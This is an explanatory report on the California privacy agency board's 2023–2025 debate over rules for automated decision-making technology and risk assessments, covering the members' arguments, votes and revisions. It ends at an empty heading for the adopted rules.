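# The California privacy agency's board dispute over automated decision-making rules, 2023 to 2026

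## The law, the agency and the first drafts, 2020 to February 2024

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) writes and enforces rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general law on what businesses may do with personal information. From late 2023, the board's five voting members disagreed over draft rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and on risk assessments, in which a business weighs the privacy risks of using personal information against the benefits. Alastair Mactaggart, the board member who had led the campaign for the law, thought the drafts were so broad that they would cover almost all software. Other members and the agency's staff wanted people to have some protection whenever a computer helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care.

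### Proposition 24 and the agency

Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy initiative before voters in 2018, but withdrew it when the legislature passed the CCPA instead. Voters approved his second measure, Proposition 24, in November 2020. At a December 2023 board meeting, Mactaggart recalled the "election to get this passed" and a 2019 push in the legislature to weaken the law, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023).

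Proposition 24 gave consumers the right to correct their data and to limit the use of sensitive information. It extended the existing right to stop the sale of data to cover "sharing" data for advertising across different companies' sites. It also created the agency, which took over rule-writing from the state attorney general. The law's temporary exemption for employees, contractors and job applicants expired at the start of 2023, so workers now have the same rights against an employer as customers have against a shop. No other state's general privacy law went that far, and much of the later argument was about the workplace.

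The CCPA applies to businesses with more than about $25 million in yearly revenue, and to smaller ones that handle many people's data or earn most of their revenue from selling it. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, gave the board a rough first estimate that 20,000 to 30,000 California firms were above the revenue threshold.

The governor appoints the chair and one other board member; the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. In December 2023 the chair was Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley. The other members were Mactaggart; Vinhcent Le, a lawyer who worked on technology and racial equity; Lydia de la Torre, a privacy lawyer and law teacher; and Jeffrey Worthe, a real estate executive. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, ran the agency day to day as executive director. Agency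 lawyers, including Kristen Anderson and Neelofer Shaikh, drafted rules and defended them at meetings, but only the five board members voted.

Those members could not settle their differences in private. California's Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act bars a majority of a state board from discussing its business outside an announced public meeting, whether together or through a chain of private conversations. A majority of the five-member board is three, so two members can work together privately, and de la Torre and Le had done so for about two years as a subcommittee on the new rules. The other members could give comments to staff in what Urban called "one-way" conversations, but staff could not pass one member's views to another. In December, de la Torre reminded colleagues that if they were "in different places", they should have that conversation at a board meeting.

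Rulemaking runs in stages under the state's Administrative Procedure Act. Staff and board members start with informal drafts that have no legal force. The board then tells staff to prepare the formal package, including a statement of reasons and an economic assessment, and votes again on whether to release it. Formal rulemaking opens with a published notice and at least 45 days of public comment. If the agency changes the text, it must take further comment. After the board adopts a final version, the Office of Administrative Law checks it for clarity and legal authority. A vote to "advance" a draft therefore does not adopt the rules, but it does set the text that economists and lawyers will work on for months.

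### The two instructions

The dispute turned on two items in section 1798.185 of the Civil Code, which lists the subjects on which the agency must make rules.

- **Paragraph (a)(15)** concerns businesses whose processing of personal information presents "significant risk" to consumers' privacy or security. They must carry out yearly cybersecurity audits and regularly submit risk assessments to the agency. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits.
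- **Paragraph (a)(16)** calls for rules on consumers' "access and opt-out rights" where businesses use ADMT, "including profiling". A business that answers an access request must give meaningful information about the logic of the process and its likely outcome for the consumer, a duty that staff restated in their slides for the board, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2023).

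A later amendment renumbered the paragraphs as (a)(14) and (a)(15), so recent citations to (a)(15) refer to the ADMT instruction. The board members used the old numbers in their debate.

The phrase "significant risk" applies only to the risk-assessment instruction. The ADMT instruction has no such condition, does not define ADMT, and does not require that the machine decide by itself. The statute does define profiling, roughly as the automated processing of personal information to analyze or predict things such as a person's health, behavior or performance at work. But that definition is open-ended. Anderson pointed out at a later meeting that it includes the words "as further defined by regulations" (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting*, 2024).

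Anyone who thought the risk assessments too broad could therefore cite a phrase in the statute. The case against broad opt-outs was harder to make from the text, so it had to rest on the law's purpose or on comparison with narrower laws, chiefly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Colorado's privacy act. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Anderson told the board in December that California's instruction had neither limit.

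### The draft of November 2023

At a meeting in July 2023, the board spent most of its discussion on which businesses the coming rules should cover, according to WilmerHale's *CPPA Holds Meeting To Discuss Regulations For Automated Decision-Making Technology, Cybersecurity Audits* (2023). The agency published its first draft rules on automated decision-making technology on 27 November, as reported in the National Law Review's *California Privacy Protection Agency Proposes Draft Rules Automated Decision Making* (2023). The text was for discussion, and formal rulemaking had not started, according to a note in the agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023).

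Staff defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as any system, software or process that handles personal information and uses computation, in whole or in part, to make or carry out a decision or to "facilitate human decision making". The last phrase caused most of the problems because, on a plain reading, it covers a spreadsheet of sales figures that a manager consults before promoting someone.

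Being ADMT did not by itself create any duty. The draft attached duties to particular uses:

- decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", in areas such as lending, housing, insurance, education, employment and health care (later drafts shortened this to "significant decisions");
- profiling of employees, contractors, job applicants or students;
- profiling of people in publicly accessible places;
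- profiling for behavioral advertising, including ads based only on what a person does within one company's own services;
- profiling of children under 16, and the use of personal information to train ADMT, both of which staff put forward as options for discussion.

For each of these, a business would have to notify consumers beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how it had used the technology on them. The opt-out had exceptions for security, fraud prevention and safety, and for cases where the business could not provide a requested good or service any other way. To use that last exception, the business would have to rebut a presumption, written in by staff, that an alternative existed if anyone in the same or a similar industry had ever used one. None of the exceptions applied to behavioral advertising.

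The companion draft on risk assessments used many of the same triggers. Among other things, a business would have to explain why it used ADMT instead of manual processing, list possible harms to consumers, and report whether it had tested the system for validity, reliability and fairness.

### The meeting of 8 December 2023

At the December meeting, Mactaggart complained mainly that the definition was "basically software". He said a small firm that bought a bookkeeping package would have to justify the purchase to a regulator: "why did you buy this accounting software and not another one?" He doubted that the answer would improve anyone's privacy. He also thought a recent federal court injunction against California's children's design code cast doubt on rules that make a business state opinions about psychological or discriminatory harm.

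Le answered that the rules covered only companies that were large or data-heavy and that made decisions about things like jobs or health care. He said testing for validity and fairness was a small part of what the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, already recommended for AI systems. At a minimum, he said, businesses making critical decisions "have to assess whether their systems work". Shaikh likewise said that the rules applied only to listed uses of ADMT.

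That is a fair answer to the bookkeeping example, but the objection still had force because the list itself was loosely worded. Mactaggart said the provision on profiling in publicly accessible places would, as written, cover someone standing in the street and looking up a restaurant on a phone. Staff more or less conceded this defect. Shaikh replied that they had meant things like facial recognition and license-plate readers and could reword the provision, and Le offered to add the word "systematic".

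De la Torre took a position between the two. She said many of Mactaggart's concerns came from the definition. She supported strong rules for important decisions, but she thought people worried about systems that decide without transparency or human involvement, not about technology itself. The board could fix the problem by narrowing the definition or reducing the duties attached to it. Mactaggart said he was "somewhat indifferent" as to which. Shaikh recommended leaving the definition largely intact until businesses that used the tools had commented on it.

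The sharpest exchange in the California Privacy Protection Agency transcript was about employee profiling. Mactaggart wanted to strike the opt-out for it. He said employees should know about monitoring, but that software that checks whether truck drivers have slept or how many calls a call-center worker takes is part of the job. The board, he said, was running a privacy agency, not "an HR agency". Urban cited research by the scholar Karen Levy suggesting that intense surveillance of truckers did not reliably improve safety. Shaikh gave the example of a job applicant whose interviewer uses emotion-recognition software, and argued that it is much harder to leave a workplace than a website.

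De la Torre proposed a right to opt out of "intrusive profiling", with a name that people would understand and fewer exceptions. Shaikh warned that the statute did not use the term "intrusive" and that defining it clearly enough for the Office of Administrative Law would require the same decisions about where to draw the line. Mactaggart suggested asking what an employee would reasonably expect.

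Mactaggart supported parts of the draft. He liked the idea of covering major decisions about health or money, with some tightening on gig work. He called himself "a big fan" of including behavioral advertising, and was content to seek public comment on the provisions for children and for training. He also conceded a point on risk assessments. When he questioned why a business should disclose its expected profit from using personal information, Shaikh and Le replied that nobody can weigh benefits against risks without knowing the benefits, and he told Le that this was well said.

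The examples reflected a disagreement about whether it is easier to strengthen weak rules or relax strict ones. Mactaggart wanted to "start with less" and add requirements later. Urban thought companies were already building these systems, and repeated a saying among privacy specialists that it is easier to "bake privacy in than to bolt it on afterwards". She preferred to start with a protective text and relax it if businesses showed that it did not work. Neither could cite cost figures, because the economists had barely begun their work.

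Outside speakers disagreed about the draft. The California Chamber of Commerce said the opt-outs for advertising and training amounted to rewriting the law. Consumer Reports welcomed the broad definition, arguing that automated tools can be risky even when a human reviewer can step in.

There was also some confusion about whose draft the ADMT text was. De la Torre said that staff had written it, that it should have been labeled as theirs, and that the subcommittee had not had "a full opportunity to review it". Laird disagreed, saying that staff had held several rounds of discussion with the subcommittee. Both accounts can be true, because the subcommittee could have discussed the draft without approving it. The list of materials on the California Privacy Protection Agency's *December 8, 2023 Board Meeting* (2023) page supports de la Torre on the narrower question of whose draft it was. It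 lists the risk-assessment draft as the subcommittee's, but not the ADMT draft.

The board then voted 5–0 three times. It advanced the cybersecurity audit rules, the least disputed of the three drafts, toward formal rulemaking, though Mactaggart noted for the record that he still objected to a sentence about harms. It sent the risk-assessment and ADMT drafts back to staff, who were to consider the discussion, hear from members individually and return with new versions. De la Torre had hoped to bring back a subcommittee version of the ADMT rules, but Le thought staff should do the rewriting because the full board had given so much feedback.

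De la Torre and Mactaggart both worried about what would happen next. Mactaggart said that if members saw the text again only when the whole package was ready, anyone who objected would be derailing months of work. Urban reworded the motions so that staff would return with drafts for "possible" advancement, and de la Torre asked to see them in January if feasible. Staff met members separately over the winter and brought the revised drafts to the board on 8 March 2024, by which time de la Torre was preparing to step down.

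## March 2024: how much software the rules should cover, and the 3–2 vote

According to Technology Law's *California Releases Updated Draft CPRA Regs Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the agency published its revised text on 23 February 2024, two weeks before the board met. Staff had narrowed the definition of ADMT and given businesses new ways to avoid offering an opt-out. Le was "a little unhappy" with some of the changes, which he thought gave away too much. Mactaggart thought the draft was "materially the same" as the one he had criticized in December.

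### The new definition and the opt-out exceptions

The December text had covered software that merely helped a person decide. Under the CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), the technology had to carry out a decision itself, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. Software substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as "a key factor". The draft's example was a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor", which left unclear whether a key factor had to be a primary one. For example, a test score might be one of four things that matter to a hiring manager without being the main one.

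Staff also excluded everyday tools such as spreadsheets, calculators, databases, spellcheckers and firewalls from the definition of ADMT, as long as they did not execute, replace or substantially facilitate a decision. The exclusion gave businesses some reassurance but hardly changed the test. A business that used spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to fire would still be using ADMT.

De la Torre asked whether that example covered her own grading spreadsheet, which gave 70% weight to a student's grade and 30% to participation. Urban replied that the grading standard determined the decision and the spreadsheet only did the arithmetic. That reasoning would exempt too much, including the firing formula, which also applies a standard that a manager chose. Le said the example was included because someone could build an entire automated decision system in Excel. De la Torre wanted the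 text to specify a complex formula.

As before, businesses had duties only for listed uses of ADMT. The draft now specified which decisions counted as significant. In employment, these included hiring, promotion, firing, pay, bonuses and the assignment of work. In education, they included admission, diplomas and expulsion. Profiling of workers, students and people in public places was covered only if it involved "systematic observation", a limit that addressed Mactaggart's December example of someone on the street looking up a restaurant.

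The December exception for security, fraud prevention and safety remained, and staff added two more:

- **Human appeal.** A business could refuse opt-outs from any significant decision if it let people appeal to a qualified reviewer with authority to overturn the result. The reviewer had to consider whatever information the person supplied.
- **Evaluation.** A business could refuse opt-outs from hiring, admission, work assignment and pay decisions, and from profiling of workers and students, if it had checked that the technology worked as intended and did not discriminate. It also needed safeguards to keep it that way, and could use the technology only for that purpose. A business that bought its software could review the vendor's evaluation instead of doing its own.

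Anderson explained the evaluation exception by saying that an employer screening thousands of resumes for a job that starts the same day, or assigning work to hundreds of people almost instantly, could not easily run a manual process as well. The exception did not cover firing someone or refusing a loan, where the business generally had to offer an appeal or an opt-out. Neither exception applied to behavioral advertising or AI training. A chart in the CPPA's *Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* (2024) shows that the exceptions removed only the requirement to offer an opt-out. The business still had to give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and write a risk assessment.

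### Mactaggart's objections and the replies

Mactaggart's main objection was still that the definition covered nearly all software. He said people routinely look at software output before making decisions, and the draft treated this as automated decision-making. In the California Privacy Protection Agency transcript, Urban answers that the definition was only one of several thresholds. The business also had to be large enough, or handle enough data, for the CCPA to apply, and the use of the technology had to be on the list. Shaikh added that software had to play "a very meaningful role" in the decision.

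When Le and Urban reminded him that only significant decisions counted, Mactaggart listed housing, finance, education, employment, health care and essential goods, and said, "You're talking about the economy." He had a point about businesses, because every large business hires people and assigns them work, but he exaggerated how much software the rules would cover. The accounting package he had worried about in December would not be covered unless the firm used it for something like setting a person's bonus.

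Some of his narrower examples were easier to deal with. He said a lender's use of a credit report would count as ADMT, and Shaikh replied that the CCPA exempts information covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. He also asked what it meant for a decision to result in "access to" a service, and whether that included seeing an advertisement or having a bank on the corner. Le agreed that the phrase might be too broad, and Shaikh offered to fix it before or during formal rulemaking.

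He next objected that every covered business would have to write a risk assessment, although the statute requires one only where processing presents "significant risk". Le said the requirement would apply to businesses with over $25 million in revenue that used ADMT for significant decisions. De la Torre corrected him on both points. Smaller businesses with enough records were also covered, and businesses would also need an assessment if they sold personal information or processed sensitive information for anything beyond routine uses such as payroll and benefits.

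Le also argued that banks and insurers already had staff who did this kind of work. That argument is reasonable for banks, but it doesn't apply to a restaurant chain that assigns shifts with scheduling software. Mactaggart's prediction looks roughly right for large employers. The draft classified every listed use as presenting significant risk, regardless of whether a particular scheduling tool was risky.

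Mactaggart's third argument was that the law was meant to protect privacy. Nobody would argue against a more just and equitable society, he said, "but we're talking about privacy". He said people could already see and correct the data a business held about them. He did not see how a small business invaded anyone's privacy by buying off-the-shelf software, and he thought automated decisions might be better for privacy than human ones.

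Le replied that using someone's data to make an inaccurate or biased decision about them was itself a privacy harm. He pointed to California's racial wealth gap and said people who felt shut out by these systems deserved some assurance that the decisions were accurate. He thought that if the rules reached the whole economy, that was where people needed the rights. Urban said personal information did no harm until someone did something with it, and called both positions reasonable.

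The disagreement matters more for risk assessments than for opt-outs. The statute requires businesses to weigh risks to privacy, and the draft suggested that they consider discrimination, lower pay, higher prices and stress, a list that stretches the ordinary meaning of "privacy". The instruction on opt-outs has no such privacy test, and Shaikh relied on its breadth when she said California's mandate was wider than Colorado's, which covered only profiling that led to important decisions.

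Mactaggart answered that the CCPA's wording came from the GDPR, along with its limit to solely automated decisions. But Proposition 24 borrowed the European language without the word "solely", which weakens his argument because it suggests that the drafters did not want the limit, or at least did not write it down.

In defending the framework, Soltani accepted that the CCPA required the agency to harmonize its rules with other laws and consider innovation, but he said its "guiding light" was protecting consumer privacy. He also said California should lead on consumer protection as well as technology. This is a good reason not to copy Colorado automatically, but it leaves open Mactaggart's question of whether a biased hiring decision is a privacy problem.

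Finally, Mactaggart thought it was "crazy" for staff to write rules that covered everything and then add exceptions. He wanted a narrow rule for machines that decide without human review. De la Torre partly agreed, saying a broad rule would produce so many notices that they would become "wallpaper", like the chemical warning labels that Californians no longer read.

Le thought the exceptions were so broad that they eliminated many of the opt-outs. (The transcript mistakenly attributes this passage to Mactaggart.) He did not expect any business to choose opt-outs when it could offer an appeal instead, and thought more human appeals would be a good result. He also preferred to start with a broad rule for tactical reasons. Industry files most of the public comments, so the agency would hear plenty about how to narrow a broad rule, but few groups had the resources to argue for widening a narrow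 one. A rule's estimated cost also falls when it is narrowed and rises when it is expanded.

Urban asked Mactaggart how he would change the text. Mactaggart said Colorado's approach was simpler, but he did not offer a definition. Le said he had been asking industry for better wording for three years and had rarely received any. The few suggestions he got, such as exempting decisions that a human "meaningfully" makes, raised the same difficulty as "key factor".

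### An admissions decision under three laws

Suppose a for-profit school buys software that scores applicants, and an admissions officer relies heavily on the score but makes the final decision.

As board members read it, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply because a person makes the decision. European law was already less clear than that, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

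Colorado imposed two separate duties, which the board sometimes treated as one in its argument. The Code of Colorado Regulations' *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* gave people a right to opt out of profiling used in decisions about education enrollment, among other things. Mactaggart and Le agreed that a business could refuse the opt-out if a human took part in the decision. Mactaggart said a business could not use a token human to get around the rule, so a school could refuse if its officer really considered the application, but probably not if the officer simply approved the software's recommendation.

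Mactaggart was wrong, however, to say that human involvement meant the business was "not even covered". Le pointed out that the business still had to give people information. The Code of Colorado Regulations required it to explain the software's logic, the role of any human, and the outcome of any evaluation for accuracy or bias.

Shaikh was right that Colorado's duty to assess risks applied even when a human made the decision, since the Code of Colorado Regulations expressly covered "Human Involved Automated Processing". But de la Torre and Mactaggart were right that Colorado had a higher threshold than California's draft. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Data protection assessments* required an assessment of profiling only if the profiling presented a reasonably foreseeable risk of certain harms, such as unfair treatment or unlawful disparate impact. This limit is in both the statute and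 the rules, though de la Torre thought it was only in the statute. The limit might not help the school much, since disparate impact is an obvious risk of scoring applicants.

Under the California draft, the score would be a key factor in a significant decision, so the school would have to notify applicants and let them opt out, even with the officer involved. The school could avoid the opt-out by letting applicants appeal to someone who could reverse the decision, or by evaluating the software.

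| Law | Can the applicant opt out? | Must the school assess the risks? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, if the officer really decides and the score is not itself the decision | Article 22 does not deal with this |
| Colorado, as of 2024 | No, if the officer is genuinely involved | Yes, if a listed harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| California draft, March 2024 | Yes, unless the school offers an appeal or has evaluated the software | Yes |

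Le therefore had some basis for calling the California and Colorado opt-outs similar. The difference, as he put it, was between having a human somewhere in the process and having to offer an appeal. That could matter a good deal to a rejected applicant. Colorado was also no guide to the workplace, because its privacy law did not cover employees, as de la Torre noted. (The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) belong to a later rulemaking.)

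### Complaints that the draft was too weak

Business groups repeated Mactaggart's criticisms during public comment. The California Chamber of Commerce said the definition still covered simple algorithms and spreadsheet software. Unions and privacy groups also objected to the definition, because they thought it was too easy to avoid.

Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said a company could claim that its software was not a key factor. It would then not have to give notice, so nobody outside the company would know the software existed or be able to challenge the claim. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said similar wording had hampered compliance with New York City's law on bias in hiring software. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said an algorithm could discriminate even if it was one of several factors.

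Le had raised this serious problem with the key-factor test himself at the start of the debate. He suggested as a rule of thumb that if four-fifths of a company's decisions matched the software's output, that might be a sign that the software was substantially facilitating them. A match could also mean that the software and the people were both right, but this test would at least give an investigator something to check.

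Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association said that having a human in the process might not help. Hospitals often describe their algorithms as advisory, O'Neal said, but many nurses risk discipline if they do not follow the recommendations. Time pressure and fear of liability also lead nurses to follow them, and would influence human reviewers too. Tsukayama cited research showing that people tend to accept a system's output even when it is clearly wrong. She also thought an appeal was a poor substitute for an opt-out, because a person would have to persuade an employee of the business instead of just stating a preference.

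Gedye gave the example of a renter whom screening software wrongly matches to someone with the same name and a criminal record. The renter might wait 15 days for notice of the refusal and another 45 for an explanation. By the time the renter could appeal, the apartment would probably be gone. Consumer Reports also wanted the agency to restore a requirement, dropped since December, that businesses state in their notices whether they had tested their software for validity and fairness.

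### De la Torre's proposed delay and the vote

The law firm Mintz's *Further Updates to the CPPA Proposed Regulations* describes two disputes at the meeting, one over scope and one over timing. De la Torre, who connected the two, expected a lawsuit over whether the agency had exceeded its authority, and thought the agency would struggle to win without five votes, including Mactaggart's. She said he "literally wrote the law", and that the group behind Proposition 24, Californians for Consumer Privacy, might get involved in the case. If the agency lost, it could lose its delegated authority as well as the rules.

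Mactaggart said he did not think he was "that special", and Le said all their votes were equal. Courts generally ask what voters understood an initiative to mean, so its drafter's later opinions carry limited weight. But de la Torre's practical point was sound, because anyone suing the agency would want to quote Mactaggart.

De la Torre proposed waiting two months while a subcommittee that included Mactaggart worked with staff on the rules' scope and sought the governor's views on whether the draft fit his executive order on generative AI. Laird said staff had briefed the governor's office on the new version and received no comments. De la Torre also worried that staff would have to redo their paperwork if the board changed the text later. Soltani had said earlier that major changes in July could add about four months of economic analysis, followed by a 60-day review at the Department of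 Finance.

Worthe was willing to take that risk. He said the board had spent years on the rules and two knowledgeable members still disagreed about what the same words meant, so it was time to hear from other people. He expected a lawsuit whatever the text said, and thought the vote that needed to be 5–0 was the one to adopt the final rules. Urban also preferred outside information to more time, and did not want a subcommittee to limit other members' conversations with staff. Le said for the record, in case a court ever read the transcript, that he thought the draft was within the statute, and Laird agreed.

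At Mactaggart's request, Urban separated a package of updates to existing CCPA rules, which the board passed 5–0. The remaining motion authorized staff to advance the risk-assessment and ADMT rules "to formal rulemaking up through commencement of the 45 day public comment period". It also let staff make changes for clarity or legal compliance, and add Le's suggestion that the short risk assessments sent to the agency should list a company's safeguards. Urban had chosen "authorize" over "direct" so that staff could stop if they found the text needed more work.

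Le moved the motion and Worthe seconded it. It passed 3–2, with Le, Worthe and Urban in favor and de la Torre and Mactaggart against. De la Torre said she was voting against something she had worked on for three years because she feared losing it in court. Consumer Watchdog's *Are Draft AI Regs Too Strong or Too Weak?* called the vote the most divided in the agency's short history.

Despite the wording of the motion, formal rulemaking still needed a second vote. The National Law Review's *CPPA Board Holds Meeting on Revised Draft Regulations for Risk Assessment* (2024) reported that the rulemaking was expected to begin in July. The board had also not settled what "key factor" meant. Mactaggart, who said he had not discussed the draft with anyone since December, promised to make appointments with staff. Meanwhile, staff presented the draft to the public, including at a session in Sacramento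 on 22 May that the CPPA (2024) transcribed.

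## 2025 and 2026: what was cut, what was adopted and what has happened since

The board voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking in November 2024, four months later than expected. Soltani announced his resignation at the same meeting, as Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024) reported, and Le had also left by the time the board discussed the public comments. Tom Kemp, who had worked on the state's data-broker law, became executive director in April 2025. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher, had taken Le's seat on the board, and Drew Liebert had joined after de la Torre left.

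The comment period closed in late February, according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). Worthe brought a binder of 626 distinct comments to the next meeting, on 4 April. Staff told the board that the comments showed no consensus on the definition of ADMT. Civil society groups wanted it to include software that merely assists a person, while businesses wanted it to cover only decisions made entirely by machine. Many consumers had sent form letters supporting the draft as it stood.

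### Mactaggart's motion to pause

Mactaggart said the comments had convinced him that the agency would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties". In the transcript published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), he lists six legal objections:

- The rules told businesses too precisely how to carry out cybersecurity audits.
- Risk assessments forced businesses to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
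- So did the notices that businesses had to give before using ADMT.
- "Behavioral advertising" was a new term with no basis in the statute.
- The rules would destroy advertising by a business to its own customers, which Proposition 24 had deliberately allowed.
- The statute said so little about ADMT that such extensive rules amounted to an unconstitutional delegation of power.

The argument about risk assessments had some precedent. In August 2024, a federal appeals court had upheld an injunction against the reports that California's children's design code required. But companies had to give their opinions in those reports on content that might harm children, and a report on how a company uses personal data is less like an opinion of that kind.

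Mactaggart also weakened his own case by confirming that the drafters of Proposition 24 had deliberately left out the word "solely", which the GDPR uses, because they "didn't want that huge loophole". He now wished they had kept it, because the agency was trying to "regulate AI through the back door of privacy". He said the agency's approach would help people who wanted Congress to override California's law.

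He moved to have staff report on the legal risks and to pause the agency's work on all three sets of rules in the meantime. Urban replied that staff had considered those risks from the beginning. She said she would not vote for a public report, because it would give up the confidentiality of the agency's legal advice. Liebert worried about giving opponents a "blueprint" for a lawsuit. Laird, who had already given the board confidential advice several times, found the suggestion that the work had not been done "a little bit frustrating".

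Worthe's position had changed the most. He had voted to advance the rules in March 2024 so that the public could comment, but he now thought they went too far in places. He suggested removing ADMT entirely, arguing that voters in 2020 could not have meant the agency to regulate AI. Urban answered that the statute required rules on the subject, so leaving them out would also create a legal risk. Worthe then proposed narrowing the text first and analyzing the remaining risk afterwards, and the board did so. Mactaggart's motion never came to a vote because staff agreed to provide the legal advice without one.

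### Human involvement

Staff offered three replacements for the definition of ADMT. The first, adapted from a state law on government software, would have covered technology that assists a decision, and the third would have covered only fully automated decisions. With Nonnecke absent, the other four members agreed on the second, under which software is not ADMT if a qualified person is properly involved in the decision.

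The test requires the person to know how to interpret and use the software's output, to review it along with other relevant information, and to have authority to change the decision. This test replaced the "key factor" test, which depended on how much the output mattered. A manager can now rely heavily on a score without bringing the software under the rules, provided the manager actually considers the case.

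Urban did not want to go as far as "solely", which would limit the rule to fully automated decisions. She had read about a health insurer whose doctor signed off on 60,000 claim decisions in a month. The narrower rule would not cover that insurer, because a human was technically involved. Mactaggart agreed that such a case had "got to be covered".

Swati Chintala of TechEquity, an advocacy group, criticized the new definition by citing the same insurer. She said the insurer's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and that a business could call this human involvement. She was probably wrong about the wording, since nobody can analyze a claim and the relevant records in a second. But the problem the Electronic Frontier Foundation had raised about "key factor" remained. A business decides for itself whether its reviewers meet the test, and if they do, it need not tell anyone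 about the software.

Worthe asked why the board could not use Colorado's definition. Anderson said California's Administrative Procedure Act required clearer wording than Colorado's reference to "meaningful" consideration. Mactaggart was not sure that the replacement was clearer. He pointed out that a hotel clerk knows how to interpret a booking screen, so the first part of the test did not seem to add much.

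But the new definition gave him most of what he had asked for in March 2024. Laird said a qualified human now "gets you out of this entire regulatory scheme". In that respect California went further than Colorado, which still required an explanation.

### Significant decisions and the workplace

The board then removed insurance, criminal justice and "essential goods or services" from the list of significant decisions. It also deleted the words "access to", which Mactaggart had criticized for a year. Staff agreed to state that advertising was not a significant decision.

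Members found the provision on work assignments more difficult. Mactaggart cited a company that had made 660 million assignments in California in a year, and said the board could not use a privacy law to redesign the gig economy. He argued that sending a driver to the nearest pickup was different from refusing someone a job. Urban was more concerned about gig workers who had told the agency that platforms dropped them without notice or explanation. Liebert wanted to keep the provision until he had seen more examples, and the board asked staff to consider treating gig workers and regular employees differently.

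This led back to the question of what counts as privacy. Urban, like Le a year earlier, treated discrimination based on personal information as a privacy issue, and said that courts did too. Mactaggart thought the harm was that information went somewhere its owner did not expect, "not the fact that it got processed." He said a mapping company has to know that a user is driving to a reproductive health clinic, but should not sell that fact.

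Mactaggart's test works well for maps and advertising, where people usually choose the service, but less well for hiring, because an applicant may know who has the data without knowing how a program scored it. He called it "egregious" to reject an applicant for having the wrong-sounding name, yet such a rejection involves no unexpected transfer of information.

### Advertising, AI training and profiling

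The board removed behavioral advertising with much less argument. Urban and Liebert both called the removal "a big deal", and nobody objected. Mactaggart apologized to staff for having supported the provision earlier, saying he had confused behavioral advertising with advertising based on activity across different companies' sites. Consumers kept their existing right to opt out of that cross-company advertising, and a business that sells or shares data for it would still have to write a risk assessment.

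The draft's provisions on AI training had covered technology "capable of being used" for certain purposes, such as significant decisions or identifying people. Worthe compared this to giving someone a speeding ticket for owning a fast car. He first wanted the rule to apply only once a business was using the technology that way, but Anderson pointed out that a risk assessment has to come before the activity. They settled on covering businesses that use the technology for those purposes, plan to, or let others do so. The board also removed a separate provision on training "artificial intelligence".

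The board postponed a decision on profiling workers, students and people in public places. Mactaggart still opposed an opt-out from routine workplace monitoring. He also thought a business should not have to assess the risks of key-card records or speed monitors unless it did something else with the data, such as selling it to an insurer.

Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce said the discussion of advertising was probably "the first step in the right direction since this process began". He and other business speakers still wanted the definition of automated decision-making limited to full automation. Mishal Khan, speaking for the UC Berkeley Labor Center, asked the board instead to widen the definition, strengthen workers' rights to notice and access, and give workers and unions a role in risk assessments.

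### The May draft and the new cost estimate

Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in a letter in late April that the rules could have unintended consequences and impose substantial costs. The letter may have encouraged the board to keep cutting, but it came too late to explain the changes of 4 April.

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Meeting* (2025) transcript, staff went further in the draft they presented on 1 May, proposing to remove AI training and the remaining kinds of profiling from the ADMT rules. Only significant decisions would then require notices, opt-outs and explanations. Shaikh said this would simplify the rules "at this time" and that the board could restore the provisions. Businesses would have until January 2027 to comply.

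The draft also lightened the remaining duties. A business could combine its ADMT notice with the privacy notice it already gave when collecting data, and did not have to reveal trade secrets. The human appeal exception survived, but the reviewer now had to meet the same three-part test as in the definition. If a qualified person reviews cases before the decision, the ADMT rules do not apply, whereas a business that uses that person only for appeals avoids the opt-out but must still give notice and explain its decisions. This gives businesses a strong reason to choose review before the decision, which may be better for applicants if the review is real.

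Lisa Kim, an agency lawyer, said the changes would cut direct costs in the first year by about 64%, from the original estimate of $3.5 billion to roughly $1.3 billion. Estimated ADMT costs fell by 83%, mainly because staff now expected the ADMT rules to apply to at most 10% of businesses under the CCPA. Earlier estimates were based on shares of 25%, 50% and 100%, partly because so many businesses use behavioral advertising.

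Some of the savings came from changes to cybersecurity audits rather than ADMT, and some came from a new assumption rather than changes to the rules. Audits accounted for most of the original cost, and the new draft simplified them and phased them in. The economists had assumed that between 10% and 50% of firms, depending on size, already followed a recognized security framework. Staff now assumed that all of them did, because the CCPA already required reasonable security. It is fair to exclude the cost of an existing duty from the estimate for the new rules, but doing so doesn't show that businesses will spend less. Kim called the figures preliminary and said staff had not had time for a detailed analysis.

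At her first discussion of the revisions, Nonnecke was more concerned with the quality of risk assessments. She worried that if the agency left businesses to work out what made an assessment adequate, they would be "essentially writing the exam by which they're graded". Shaikh pointed to a requirement that an executive vouch for the information sent to the agency. That makes someone accountable for the filing, though an executive can truthfully certify a poor assessment. The agency would see the full assessment only if it or the attorney general asked for it, and the public would not see it at all.

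### The adopted rules

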